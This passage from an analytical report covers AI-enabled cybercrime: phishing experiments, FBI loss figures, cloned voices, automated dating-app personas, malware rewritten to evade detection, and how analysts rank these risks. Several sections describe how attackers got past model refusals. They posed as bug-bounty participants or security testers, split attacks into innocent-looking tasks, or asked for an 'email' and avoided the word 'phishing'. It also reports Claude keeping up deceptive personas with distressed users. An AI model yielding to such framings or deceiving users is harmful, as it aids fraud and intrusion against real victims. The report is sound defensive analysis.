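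The generic AI email did no better than the generic human one, so fluent writing alone made no visible difference. Tailoring the emails did help, but a human was better at it than the AI. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets got more than twice the AI's click rate.

The AI emails still cost less per click. Each one cost about $0.03, while a manual email took seven minutes of the researcher's time, or $3.50 at an assumed $30 an hour. Each click therefore cost about $0.30 with AI and $14 by hand, so an attacker who wants many victims will accept the lower click rate.

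Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate, but this figure probably overstates its effect. Most of the people who received generic emails were employees for whom the search had found no public information, and they may differ from the rest. The researchers also sent generic emails to smaller groups of employees who did have public information, 600 people in all. Click rates in these groups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged about 6%. The 10% click rate for tailored emails is less than double that average.

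More information about a target didn't make the AI's emails more effective. Among the employees with the most material online, 6.3% clicked on a tailored email, about half the rate for everyone else who received one. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and included fewer concrete details. People with a lot of material online may also be more careful with email.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers eight simulated phishing emails each, written by an AI model at four levels of detail. The first level mentioned only the workplace, and the fourth added the person's name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that a worker said they would open the link rose by 28%, so they roughly doubled from the first level to the fourth. If 10% said they would open it at the first level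 (a hypothetical figure), about 19% would say so at the fourth.

Wrong or vague details made participants suspicious, as did requests through unusual channels. The participants had supplied the details themselves, so a criminal relying on web searches would make more mistakes. They also knew the emails were fake, and no links worked. The survey is therefore better evidence of what makes a message believable than of how many people would fall for it.

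### Between the inbox and the loss

All these click rates apply only if the email arrives. The Braunschweig researchers had configured the spam filter to let their emails through. When they tested the filter against the attack separately, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. Filters often work by matching text from earlier emails, and an email written for one person has no earlier copies.

AI can also help defenders spot such emails. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms would be rare enough for practical use. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails would hold back 100 a day at a company that receives 10,000.

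Developers can't easily stop their models from writing these messages either. Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues asked for a "phishing email", but usually wrote one when asked for an "email". Anthropic saw a similar weakness in 2026, when an Iranian group used Claude to build fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less reliable when the group split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

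Writing is also only part of the work in a phishing campaign. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that had AI choose and register web addresses, set up the servers, send the emails and watch for recipients who fell for them. The human operator mostly adjusted the instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, largely in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took mail records from at least eight. An intelligence service could have paid people to do all this, so AI mainly let it work faster and with fewer staff.

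None of the experiments measured stolen passwords or money. A click on a phishing link does no damage if the employee then closes the page, or if the login system requires a second proof of identity. So if AI doubles the number of clicks, losses may rise by much less.

### What the FBI's figures can tell us

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) contained information related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mention AI and $21,000 across all complaints.

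The average loss is about twice as high in complaints that mention AI as in all complaints, mostly because more of them involve investment fraud, where losses are very large. Investment fraud makes up 19% of the AI complaints and 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss is about $145,000 in complaints that mention AI and $118,500 overall, a difference of 22%. For all other types of crime, the averages are $14,500 and $13,100, a difference of 11%.

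| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false-relationship scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
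| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

In business email compromise, criminals use or imitate a company email account to redirect a payment. Phishing losses look low in the table partly because phishing is often only the first step, and the eventual loss may appear under another crime.

The $893 million probably leaves out many cases in which criminals used AI, because victims often can't tell. Only 0.4% of phishing complaints mention AI, although chatbots can easily write phishing emails. Many victims also never file a complaint. Losses to investment scams exceeded $8 billion, but only $632 million was linked to AI. The FBI takes this as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but the gap would be just as wide if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

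The figure can also overstate AI's effect. A victim may only suspect that a voice or photograph was fake, or may mention AI because the scammer was selling a bogus AI investment. Even where the scammer did use AI, the victim might have lost the same money without it. Complaints therefore don't measure how much AI added to the losses, which is what matters for policy.

Two hypothetical cases, both compatible with the FBI's figures, show how much estimates of AI's contribution to losses could differ. If scammers would have obtained 80% of the $893 million without AI, AI added about $180 million. If they used AI, mostly unnoticed, in scams that caused a third of all reported losses, and a tenth of that money depended on it, AI added about $700 million.

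Trends in reported losses don't show how much AI has added. The FBI didn't record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Total reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT, and then to $20.9 billion in 2025. They more than doubled in the first two years and took another three to double again. AI may still have contributed to the later growth, since whatever drove the earlier rise may have faded, but the totals contain no obvious jump.

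Counts of phishing complaints are even harder to interpret. Heiding and colleagues cite about 300,000 for 2023, compared with 191,561 in 2025, a fall of more than a third. But among people aged 60 and over, the FBI's count rose from 2,856 to 48,064 in the same period. Phishing itself is unlikely to have moved so sharply in opposite directions, so changes in how people report or classify these crimes probably explain much of the difference.

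### Cloned voices and faces

Voice-cloning software can use recordings of a person to speak new words in that person's voice. Scammers use it in distress scams, in which a parent or grandparent gets a call from what sounds like a relative in trouble who needs money at once. Victims reported losing over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, according to the FBI. That is less than 1% of the AI-linked losses, a small share for a crime that gets so much attention. Some cases may be missing because the victim still believes the voice was real or was too embarrassed to report the scam.

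Imitating a company's chief executive can bring in far more. The 135 cases of business email compromise that mention AI cost an average of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all such cases. Some involved cloned voices and others only well-written emails, but the FBI doesn't say how many of each. With so few cases, a handful of very large losses could account for the higher average. Companies that lose a lot may also be more likely to investigate and discover that AI was used.

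Recorded video probably does more financial damage than live calls. Investment fraudsters use AI-generated celebrities and business leaders to endorse fake opportunities in advertisements and video calls. One recording can reach any number of people at almost no cost per target, whereas a live impersonator has to respond to one person at a time.

Live video was still harder to fake convincingly, at least in the cases the FBI describes. In some job interviews, the applicant's lips didn't match the words, or the applicant coughed on screen without a matching sound. But these are only the cases people noticed, and a better fake wouldn't appear in the records. Relying on such flaws for long would be unwise.

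Criminals use phone calls to break into computer systems as well as to run scams. Microsoft (2025) reports that ransomware groups were moving away from phishing emails and towards voice phishing and fake technical support, in which a caller persuades staff to reset a password or allow remote access. Microsoft doesn't attribute this shift to AI, and human callers can do this without it. But each call takes up a person's time, so good voice software could reduce the labor involved, as language models have for tailored emails.

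### Automated conversation

In romance and investment fraud, the first message takes the least work. The scammer may have to chat with the victim for weeks before asking for money, and many conversations lead nowhere. If AI can keep those conversations going, it removes a labor cost that the phishing model of Heiding and colleagues leaves out.

Anthropic's September report describes the clearest case. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles users saw were personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Users had a message allowance and paid for more, so the studio made money by keeping them talking.

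Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 90 for each user. At one message a minute, a person would need about 39,000 hours to do the same work, which is two weeks of full-time work for nearly 500 people. Automation evidently saved the studio a great deal of labour. Anthropic doesn't report how much users paid, so we can't say how much they lost.

The studio still hired gig workers for live video calls and for following users back on social media, because these convinced doubtful users that the app was genuine. Another model suggested replies for the workers to send. This suggests that, in April 2026, text conversation could be automated but live proof of identity still required people.

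Anthropic found that Claude almost never stepped out of its role, and it stayed in character in some exchanges where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed how the studio made its money. A safeguard that examines one conversation at a time will have difficulty detecting this kind of fraud, because the evidence is in how the business operates as a whole.

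Large investment frauds work in a similar way but seek much larger payments. According to the FBI, scammers use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to the victim. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run much of it by forcing victims of human trafficking to work as scammers. AI may save these organisations less per conversation than it would save a scammer who pays wages, but it can work around the clock and in more languages. It could also let small groups run frauds that used to require a compound of captive workers.

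### North Korean workers with false identities

North Korea has some of its citizens work abroad or online under false identities, often as remote programmers for Western companies. Their pay brings in money for the state, and the jobs can also give them access to their employers' systems. AI can help them write CVs, answer interview questions and produce the code.

The last stage is the most unusual. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that operatives with minimal coding ability have used AI to keep engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies. The paper's source is an earlier Anthropic investigation, so the evidence covers only people whom one AI company detected. If these cases are typical, AI helps the scheme substantially, because it no longer needs well-trained programmers who can write good English.

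The FBI's figures don't show how much this scheme costs employers. Losses in employment-scam complaints that mentioned AI came to almost $13 million, but that total covers many kinds of scam and omits employers that haven't discovered the deception. An employer may even receive usable work for the salary it pays. The FBI notes that fake interviews generally seem intended to gain access to private computer networks, so the main damage may come later and be recorded as data theft.

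The wages also need to be counted separately from the cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers steal. A hired worker may sometimes help hackers get in, but counting all the stolen cryptocurrency as proceeds of false employment would exaggerate both the scheme's earnings and AI's part in it.

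## How do attackers use AI for reconnaissance and for changing malware?

Attackers use AI for reconnaissance to find, sort and summarise information about their targets. They also use it to write malware and to rewrite it once security products detect it. Both jobs used to take hours of skilled work for each target or each new version. In most recorded cases, defenders already knew the methods, and AI let attackers work faster or with fewer or less skilled people.

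### What AI saves in reconnaissance

An attacker could work out in an afternoon who approves payments at the kitchen-equipment maker and which accounting software it runs. Doing the same for 500 firms would take 500 afternoons, so attackers used to choose between studying a few victims closely and knowing little about many. With a model that can search and summarise, they have much less need to choose.

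Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers asking AI models to work out who reports to whom in the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, and which outside firms those companies deal with. One attacker asked for the exact model of computer a particular person used and for photographs of that person using it. A patient attacker with a search engine could probably have found much of this, so AI mainly saved time.

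Some groups have automated the whole task. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used AI to search for organisations' internet-facing systems and check them against known vulnerabilities. Each round of results determined where the AI looked next. Another 13 agents collected public material on a schedule, including from US military and government websites, and parts of the operation kept running while the group's members were away. The group targeted about fifty organisations around the world, but its members concentrated their hands-on work on victims in China, so the number of targets shouldn't be read as the number of break-ins.

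Defenders can't do much to prevent reconnaissance, because most of it happens outside their networks. The kitchen-equipment maker could publish less about its staff, but it also wants customers and job applicants to find it. It would do better to fix the weaknesses that a scan would reveal.

### Why cheap new versions weaken detection

Security products detect known malware partly by its signature, a pattern that analysts find in one sample and send to all their customers. The same program then fails wherever the product is running. One analyst's work can protect millions of machines, and the attacker has to produce a new version. This slows attackers down but doesn't stop them.

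If each version of a piece of malware goes undetected for 10 days and a programmer then needs 10 days to write the next one, the attacker has working malware half the time. If AI cuts the rewriting to an hour, that rises to more than 99% of the time, even though analysts detect each version as quickly as before. The attacker could also make a separate version for each victim, so that a signature based on one victim's version would not protect the next.

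Attackers had tools for automatically disguising programs long before language models existed. AI makes it easier to change the code itself. Google found two malware families, used against Ukrainian organisations, that contained large amounts of AI-written filler to make them look harmless. One checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, which served no purpose in the attack. The other still contained the model's comments pointing out which parts of the code did nothing, which helped Google's analysts recognise the filler.

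Malware can also use a model to rewrite its code after it has reached a victim's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, one version of which requested a complete rewrite from Google's Gemini model every hour. But PROMPTFLUX was still in testing and couldn't yet break into anything. It also depended on an account that Google disabled.

Attackers can change how malware's code looks much more easily than what the malware has to do. Ransomware, for example, has to open and overwrite many files whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a security product can watch for that behaviour. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, reports that the security firm ReliaQuest found attackers using AI to vary and pad their code, but found no fundamental change in how they carry out intrusions. ReliaQuest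 recommends detecting behaviour and automating the response.

That advice is sound but harder for a small firm to follow. Behavioural detection raises false alarms because backup software also reads and writes thousands of files, and somebody has to decide which alarms are real. Detection also has to cover more than malware. According to CSIS, 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, so easier malware modification made no difference to them.

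### What 832 banned accounts show

The largest public study of how attackers use AI comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and company investigators identified the accounts. The study excludes other accounts banned for such activity in that period because they lacked enough detail to show which techniques the user was attempting.

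The researchers summarised the activity on each account, picked out the techniques, and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which then had 14 goals rather than 15. They found 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering every goal.

| What people used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
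| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help with preparation, especially with building tools and making them harder to detect. Only 54 of the 832 used AI for lateral movement, but this doesn't show that AI is bad at it, because some of the others may never have got into a network.

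Between the first and second halves of the year, attackers shifted their use of AI towards work inside networks. Searches for valid accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The study also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%.

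That increase is less alarming than it sounds. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) describes an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 793 of the users over 11 months and which Verizon included in its annual breach report. Fewer than 1% of those users rated high or critical. Unless the extra month changed the results drastically, nearly all of the increase came from more users scoring medium instead of low.

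The number of techniques someone used was a poor guide to their skill. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An investigator who sees 16 techniques in one attack can therefore no longer assume that an experienced team was behind it.

Verizon also found that the median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs, and that less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. Insurance Journal's *Hackers are still trying to trick people to exploit an organization's systems* (2026) quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". Verizon added that this might be out of date by the time its report appeared.

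Verizon's conclusion applies to techniques, not to the code that implements them. A security product that looks only for the code of 55 known programs that steal passwords in a certain way may miss a 56th that uses the same technique. The finding is therefore much more reassuring for organisations that monitor behaviour than for those that rely on signatures.

### What the study leaves out

Like Anthropic's September report, the study covers only one company's customers, and only those it caught. About 80% of the users worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which may partly explain why writing malware was so common.

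Reconnaissance is also harder to catch than requests for working malware, because someone asking a chatbot who runs a company's finance department could be a salesperson. The study therefore probably understates how often attackers use AI for reconnaissance.

Risk scores may have risen because attackers became more dangerous, or because Anthropic got better at finding the dangerous ones, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Claude also improved during the year. Because the score includes the model's contribution, the same person making the same requests might have scored higher in the second half by getting more useful answers.

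The study's main limitation is that it has no comparison group of attackers working without AI. If 67% of the users had AI help with malware, some may have built something they could never have written alone, while others may have only saved an hour of typing. Individual attacks give a better idea of how much AI helps attackers.

### Two early experiments

The ransomware group FunkSec emerged in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other ransomware group. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) concluded that an inexperienced author, probably in Algeria, had written its ransomware with AI help. The comments in the group's published scripts were in perfect English, though its English was very basic elsewhere. New versions often came out just days apart, and only three antivirus engines flagged one that the author uploaded to a malware-scanning site.

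The code was poor. One program contained five copies of the routine that encrypted the victim's files, though ransomware ordinarily needs only one. Zezula (2025), in *Decrypted*, found that most samples did not work. The antivirus company Avast later released a free tool to recover the files, and by July 2025 its researchers considered the ransomware dead, after 113 listed victims.

AI probably helped this author write the program faster than he could have alone. But FunkSec's December total is weak evidence of what the program achieved. The first known sample dates from 31 December, and Zezula thinks the group began by stealing data and threatening to publish it, which requires no ransomware. Some of the data it published came from older leaks by other people. The group said AI accounted for about 20% of its operations. An inexperienced criminal could also have rented better ransomware from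 an established gang, as many did before chatbots, so the uplift here was small.

The LAMEHUG malware came from a far more experienced group. Ukraine's computer emergency team found it in July 2025, after officials received emails from hijacked accounts whose senders posed as ministry staff. The team attributed the campaign with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, according to The Hacker News (2025). Once on a victim's machine, the program sent prewritten requests to an open-weight model on Hugging Face's service and ran the commands it returned. Google calls LAMEHUG the first malware it has seen query a language model in a live operation.

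The commands did simple things, such as collecting information about the computer and copying documents. APT28 could have written them into the program, as malware authors normally do. Leaving them out may have made the program harder to recognise, but the attack would then fail if Hugging Face cut off access or the victim's network blocked the connection. LAMEHUG was the first of its kind, but CSIS cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that it was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated.

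### A zero-day that AI probably helped to make

In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had prepared an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source system administration tool. The exploit bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, and the criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google warned the tool's maker, which released a patch.

Google had high confidence that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it didn't believe the model was Gemini. The script contained long, textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These features are strong evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also cites the type of flaw, a logic error in which the developer trusted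 something that should have been checked. Conventional scanning tools tend to miss such errors, while language models are good at spotting them.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called this the first confirmed case, which is a little stronger than Google's wording. The exploit worked only with a valid username and password, which the criminals still needed to steal. Their errors in setting it up probably also hindered its use.

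Skilled criminals have found zero-days without AI for decades, and Google describes the people involved as prominent, so they might have found this one without AI or bought another. Still, a new zero-day goes beyond the familiar techniques in Verizon's data. It suggests that the strategic problem of finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them had begun to appear in ordinary crime by the spring of 2026.

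### One operator and nine agencies

Between December 2025 and February 2026, one capable attacker used two commercial AI tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to breach nine Mexican government agencies. The security firm Gambit Security investigated the breach. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands on government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. The attacker got past the models' refusals by posing as a participant in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. CSIS reports that live attacks began 40 minutes after Claude's first refusal.

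SC Media also reports the theft of nearly 195 million taxpayer records, along with civil registry files and voter lists. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so many of those records must belong to companies, dead people or people who appear more than once. The tax authority and the electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. According to Check Point, investigators learned what had happened from material on the attacker's servers. That material is good evidence of what the attacker did and typed, but it can overstate what was stolen.

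Check Point describes AI as the core of the operation, while CSIS stresses that a person directed every stage. Both descriptions can be true, because an operator can hand most of the work to AI and still decide what it does. The share of commands handled by AI shows how much work the operator handed over, but not how much of the attack would have failed without AI.

Some of the attack on nine Mexican government agencies would probably have succeeded without AI. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* reports that outdated security practices contributed significantly to the breach. A capable intruder could have exploited them by hand at one or two agencies, but it is much harder to believe that the same person could have broken into nine within about two months, learned how each network worked and sorted through data from hundreds of servers. Expert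 Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that combining manual and automated work greatly shortened the time from first access to full control. AI increased the speed of the attack and the number of victims, which made a serious difference to the government.

### Espionage with a person at the approval points

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a suspected Chinese state group set up many copies of Claude in September 2025 to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

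Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved certain steps, such as the first break-in, the use of stolen passwords to move further, and the removal of data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Even at ten minutes of review for every hour of AI work, one person could supervise six such intrusions at once.

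In practice the reviews were probably slower, because the operators had to check Claude's results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That was over a year ago. Models have since finished the AI Security Institute's hardest range without human help, so they must make fewer such mistakes or catch more of them themselves.

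The group mostly used ordinary, freely available security tools. In the 832-account study, it received the maximum risk score of 100 although it used only 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users. Its software set it apart by letting the model carry out one stage after another without waiting for instructions.

A well-funded state group could have broken into any one of these organisations with its own staff, but attacking 30 at once would have required far more people. AI therefore eased the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer considers the main limit on cyber operations, though for espionage, not sabotage.

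### Malware that agents rebuild

The Russian espionage group that automated its phishing campaigns also used AI agents to keep its malware from being detected. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's programs. When a program was detected, the agents changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use.

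The group's agents used models that any customer could buy. They copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", AI has shifted the burden of detection back to defenders, because an attacker can now replace a program faster than defenders can learn to recognise it. That qualification matters because Anthropic doesn't say how long a rebuild took, how many versions the agents produced, or what share stayed undetected in a victim's network. The agents could check a program only against the security products available to them, not against a security team that notices an employee's account copying an entire mailbox at three in the morning.

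Midnight Blizzard was breaking into governments years before language models could write useful code, and its programmers could have rebuilt the malware themselves. Some of its programs also avoided detection by stopping the victim's machine from receiving security updates. As with its phishing, AI mainly saved the group time and staff. A criminal gang without such programmers would gain more from the same set-up, because it could for the first time change its malware faster than defenders could write signatures to detect it.

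## How do analysts rank these risks, and why do they disagree?

Analysts who study past attacks mostly rank faster, cheaper versions of ordinary attacks as the top risk. Those who look ahead are more likely to rank the strongest models first. The two groups disagree mainly because they measure different things, though they accept much of the same evidence and give defenders much of the same advice.

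### Ordinary attacks first

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Jiwon Lim wrote for CSIS that fears of AI-driven attacks with new exploits are "understandable, but misplaced". Lim thinks the urgent problem is that AI makes existing attack methods faster, cheaper and available to more people. She warns against building policy around "speculative worst-case scenarios" and wants governments to focus on login security, detection and response.

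Lim expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most. The best state hackers could already do most of what AI offers them, while beginners often can't tell when a model's code is wrong. Groups in between can check the code, but before AI they lacked the staff to work quickly. Lim takes this judgement from CrowdStrike, whose examples are North Korea and the ransomware group Akira, which has hit more than 250 organisations.

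Some of Lim's evidence is weaker than her argument. She repeats Microsoft's claim that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-written phishing emails, which almost certainly comes from comparing tailored messages with a generic one. She also says North Korea's fake remote workers brought in about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that $1.46 billion of North Korea's haul that year came from one theft, at the exchange Bybit, after hackers compromised a developer's laptop at another company. Most of the money therefore came from hacking, not salaries. Her ranking doesn't depend on either figure, and Verizon's finding that attackers mostly use AI for familiar techniques supports it better.

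Anthropic reached a similar ranking in September. It accepts that AI could produce exploits at scale, but considers the risk "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", meaning the stages of an attack from reconnaissance to theft or damage. An attacker who saves time at every stage can hit more victims with fewer people, even without new exploits.

Anthropic disagrees with Lim about who gains. It argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and describes a lone activist and several criminals who each attacked many victims. It says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Better models may explain much of this difference, because a beginner has less need to spot a model's mistakes if the model makes fewer.

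### The strongest models first

In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (22 June 2026), the leaders of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote.

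The agencies' advice is much less dramatic. They want organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. They admit that these actions "are not new", and Lim recommends several of them too. The overlap makes sense, because an old server with a weak password is an easy target for both a frontier model and an ordinary criminal. The kitchen-equipment maker could follow either ranking and take the same steps. The ranking matters more to governments, which also have to decide who may use the strongest models and how much to spend on preparing for attacks that nobody has yet seen.

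Events since June have matched the agencies' timing better than their emphasis on frontier models. By late November, Britain's NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but the attackers were using cheap open models or resold access to exploit familiar weaknesses.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter dated 27 August, also stresses the short time to prepare. It warns of a "limited window" before attacks become far more widespread and sophisticated, and names hospitals and water treatment plants among the possible victims. It asks governments to pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money, and to expand trusted access to models faster. The more than 100 signatories include technology companies, banks, insurers and security vendors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about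 to explode* (2026).

Anthropic signed this letter and then published its September report, which ranks faster, larger-scale versions of ordinary attacks first. The two are compatible because the letter is a forecast and the report describes past attacks. But someone who read only the letter would get a very different idea of what worries the company most than someone who read only the report.

### Two assessments that are harder to place

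The National Academies released their expert consultation on 24 June, two days after the Five Eyes statement. The consultation contains no formal ranking or recommendations. The National Academies expect attackers to benefit first, because AI can speed up their work more easily than careful defensive work.

The consultation is close to Lim on remedies. It criticises public discussion for dwelling on headline risks, and it expects long-term security to depend less on restricting access to models than on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. It is closer to the Five Eyes agencies on how much harm is possible, warning that without AI-enabled defences, critical systems would be exposed to autonomous attacks on a scale human defenders couldn't handle.

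The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) covers risks at the frontier of AI capability and had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. When Bengio and colleagues judge how far AI has contributed to recent trends in cybercrime, they are most confident about phishing and deepfakes, where they consider a contribution very likely. They think AI probably mattered less than other factors in data theft and the development of attacks.

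That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't account for Mythos Preview or anything later. The argument about phishing is also weaker than "very likely" suggests. Bengio and colleagues note that AI can clearly write phishing messages and that several sources report attackers using it, but this doesn't show that AI makes those attackers more capable.

### Why the rankings differ

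*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July. Of the 42 who answered the optional cyber section, most were cybersecurity experts. In this group, 52% rated AI-assisted discovery and weaponisation of flaws a critical risk, compared with 35% for AI-amplified social engineering (deceiving people, as in phishing) and 25% for reconnaissance. The group is small, so the gap between the top two risks is about seven people.

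On another question, about which challenges would dominate, 70% of respondents put the speed of attacks in their top three, 68% a lower barrier for unskilled attackers and 57% the volume of attacks, all of which fit Lim's account. In their written answers, respondents saw more danger in weak basic security than in new kinds of attack. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the experts thought basic security failures would probably be the biggest cause of several other AI-related harms, including the theft of model weights. Answers from much the same people can therefore be quoted in support of either ranking.

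Much of the remaining disagreement comes from analysts looking at different time periods. Lim and Anthropic describe what attackers have done. The Five Eyes agencies and the letter's signatories forecast what attackers will soon be able to do, as does Sulmeyer when he argues that AI will relieve the shortage of experts. Evidence about past attacks can't refute these forecasts, which in turn don't show that anyone is already suffering the harm. All of these rankings predate GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range, which strengthens the case for looking ahead but adds no evidence about past attacks.

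Analysts also rank risks by different measures. In the FBI's figures for 2025, phishing produced more than twice as many complaints as investment fraud, but investment fraud cost its victims about 40 times as much. An analyst would therefore rank phishing higher when counting incidents and lower when counting losses. One who worries about the worst case might rank both below attacks that could shut down a country's hospitals, which no phishing email can do by itself.

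The order can change again when analysts try to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Bengio and colleagues cite one source for a 92.7% rise in the amount of data stolen by ten major ransomware families, and another for a 32% rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025. They group identity-based attacks with phishing. The two figures measure different things, but a ranking by growth would probably put data theft first. Bengio and colleagues put phishing ahead because they are more confident that AI contributed to its increase.

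CrowdStrike's figures have a similar problem. The company reports that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025, but Lim points out that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. The count therefore measures how widely attackers have adopted AI more than how much it helps them.

Rankings also depend on whose losses an analyst counts. The open letter concentrates on essential services, and one respondent to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues saw the highest risk at poorly funded operators of water, rural power and municipal systems. Such an operator may lose little money in an attack that leaves a town without clean water, so a ranking by financial loss would miss most of the harm.

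None of these analysts puts scams first, although investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the losses in FBI complaints that mention AI. This is partly because specialists treat scams and cyberattacks as separate topics. Anthropic reports scams and fraud separately from cyber operations, and Bengio and colleagues discuss scams and cyberattacks in different sections. Analysts ranking cybersecurity risks can therefore easily leave out a pensioner who loses her savings to a fake investment adviser, even if she would consider her case the most serious.

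### What each author stands to gain

The letter's signatories include companies that sell frontier models and companies that sell security products. Several of their requests, such as wider access to AI for defenders and more public money for defence, would bring them customers. But they also ask AI companies to provide significant funding and hands-on support, which would cost those companies money, so the letter doesn't only serve the signatories' commercial interests.

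Anthropic has mixed incentives. It wants to sell its model to more people, and a model famous for writing exploits looks less exceptional if the main danger is speed across all stages of an attack. But the report also describes in detail how criminals and spies used Anthropic's own products, which few companies would volunteer without some wider purpose.

The Five Eyes agencies' bias is more likely to come from fear of blame than from profit. An agency that misses a national disaster will face an inquiry, but a false alarm may bring only some complaints about its budget. This gives the agencies a reason to warn early, but they also see classified reports that might justify the warnings, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the incentive or the evidence matters more.

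Lim has no obvious product to sell, and a philanthropic fund paid for the National Academies consultation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. Its involvement is a reason to look closely at how the questions were worded, but we shouldn't assume that respondents gave the answers the institute wanted, since many of them blamed ordinary neglect in their written answers.

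### Are autonomous attacks still "largely aspirational"?

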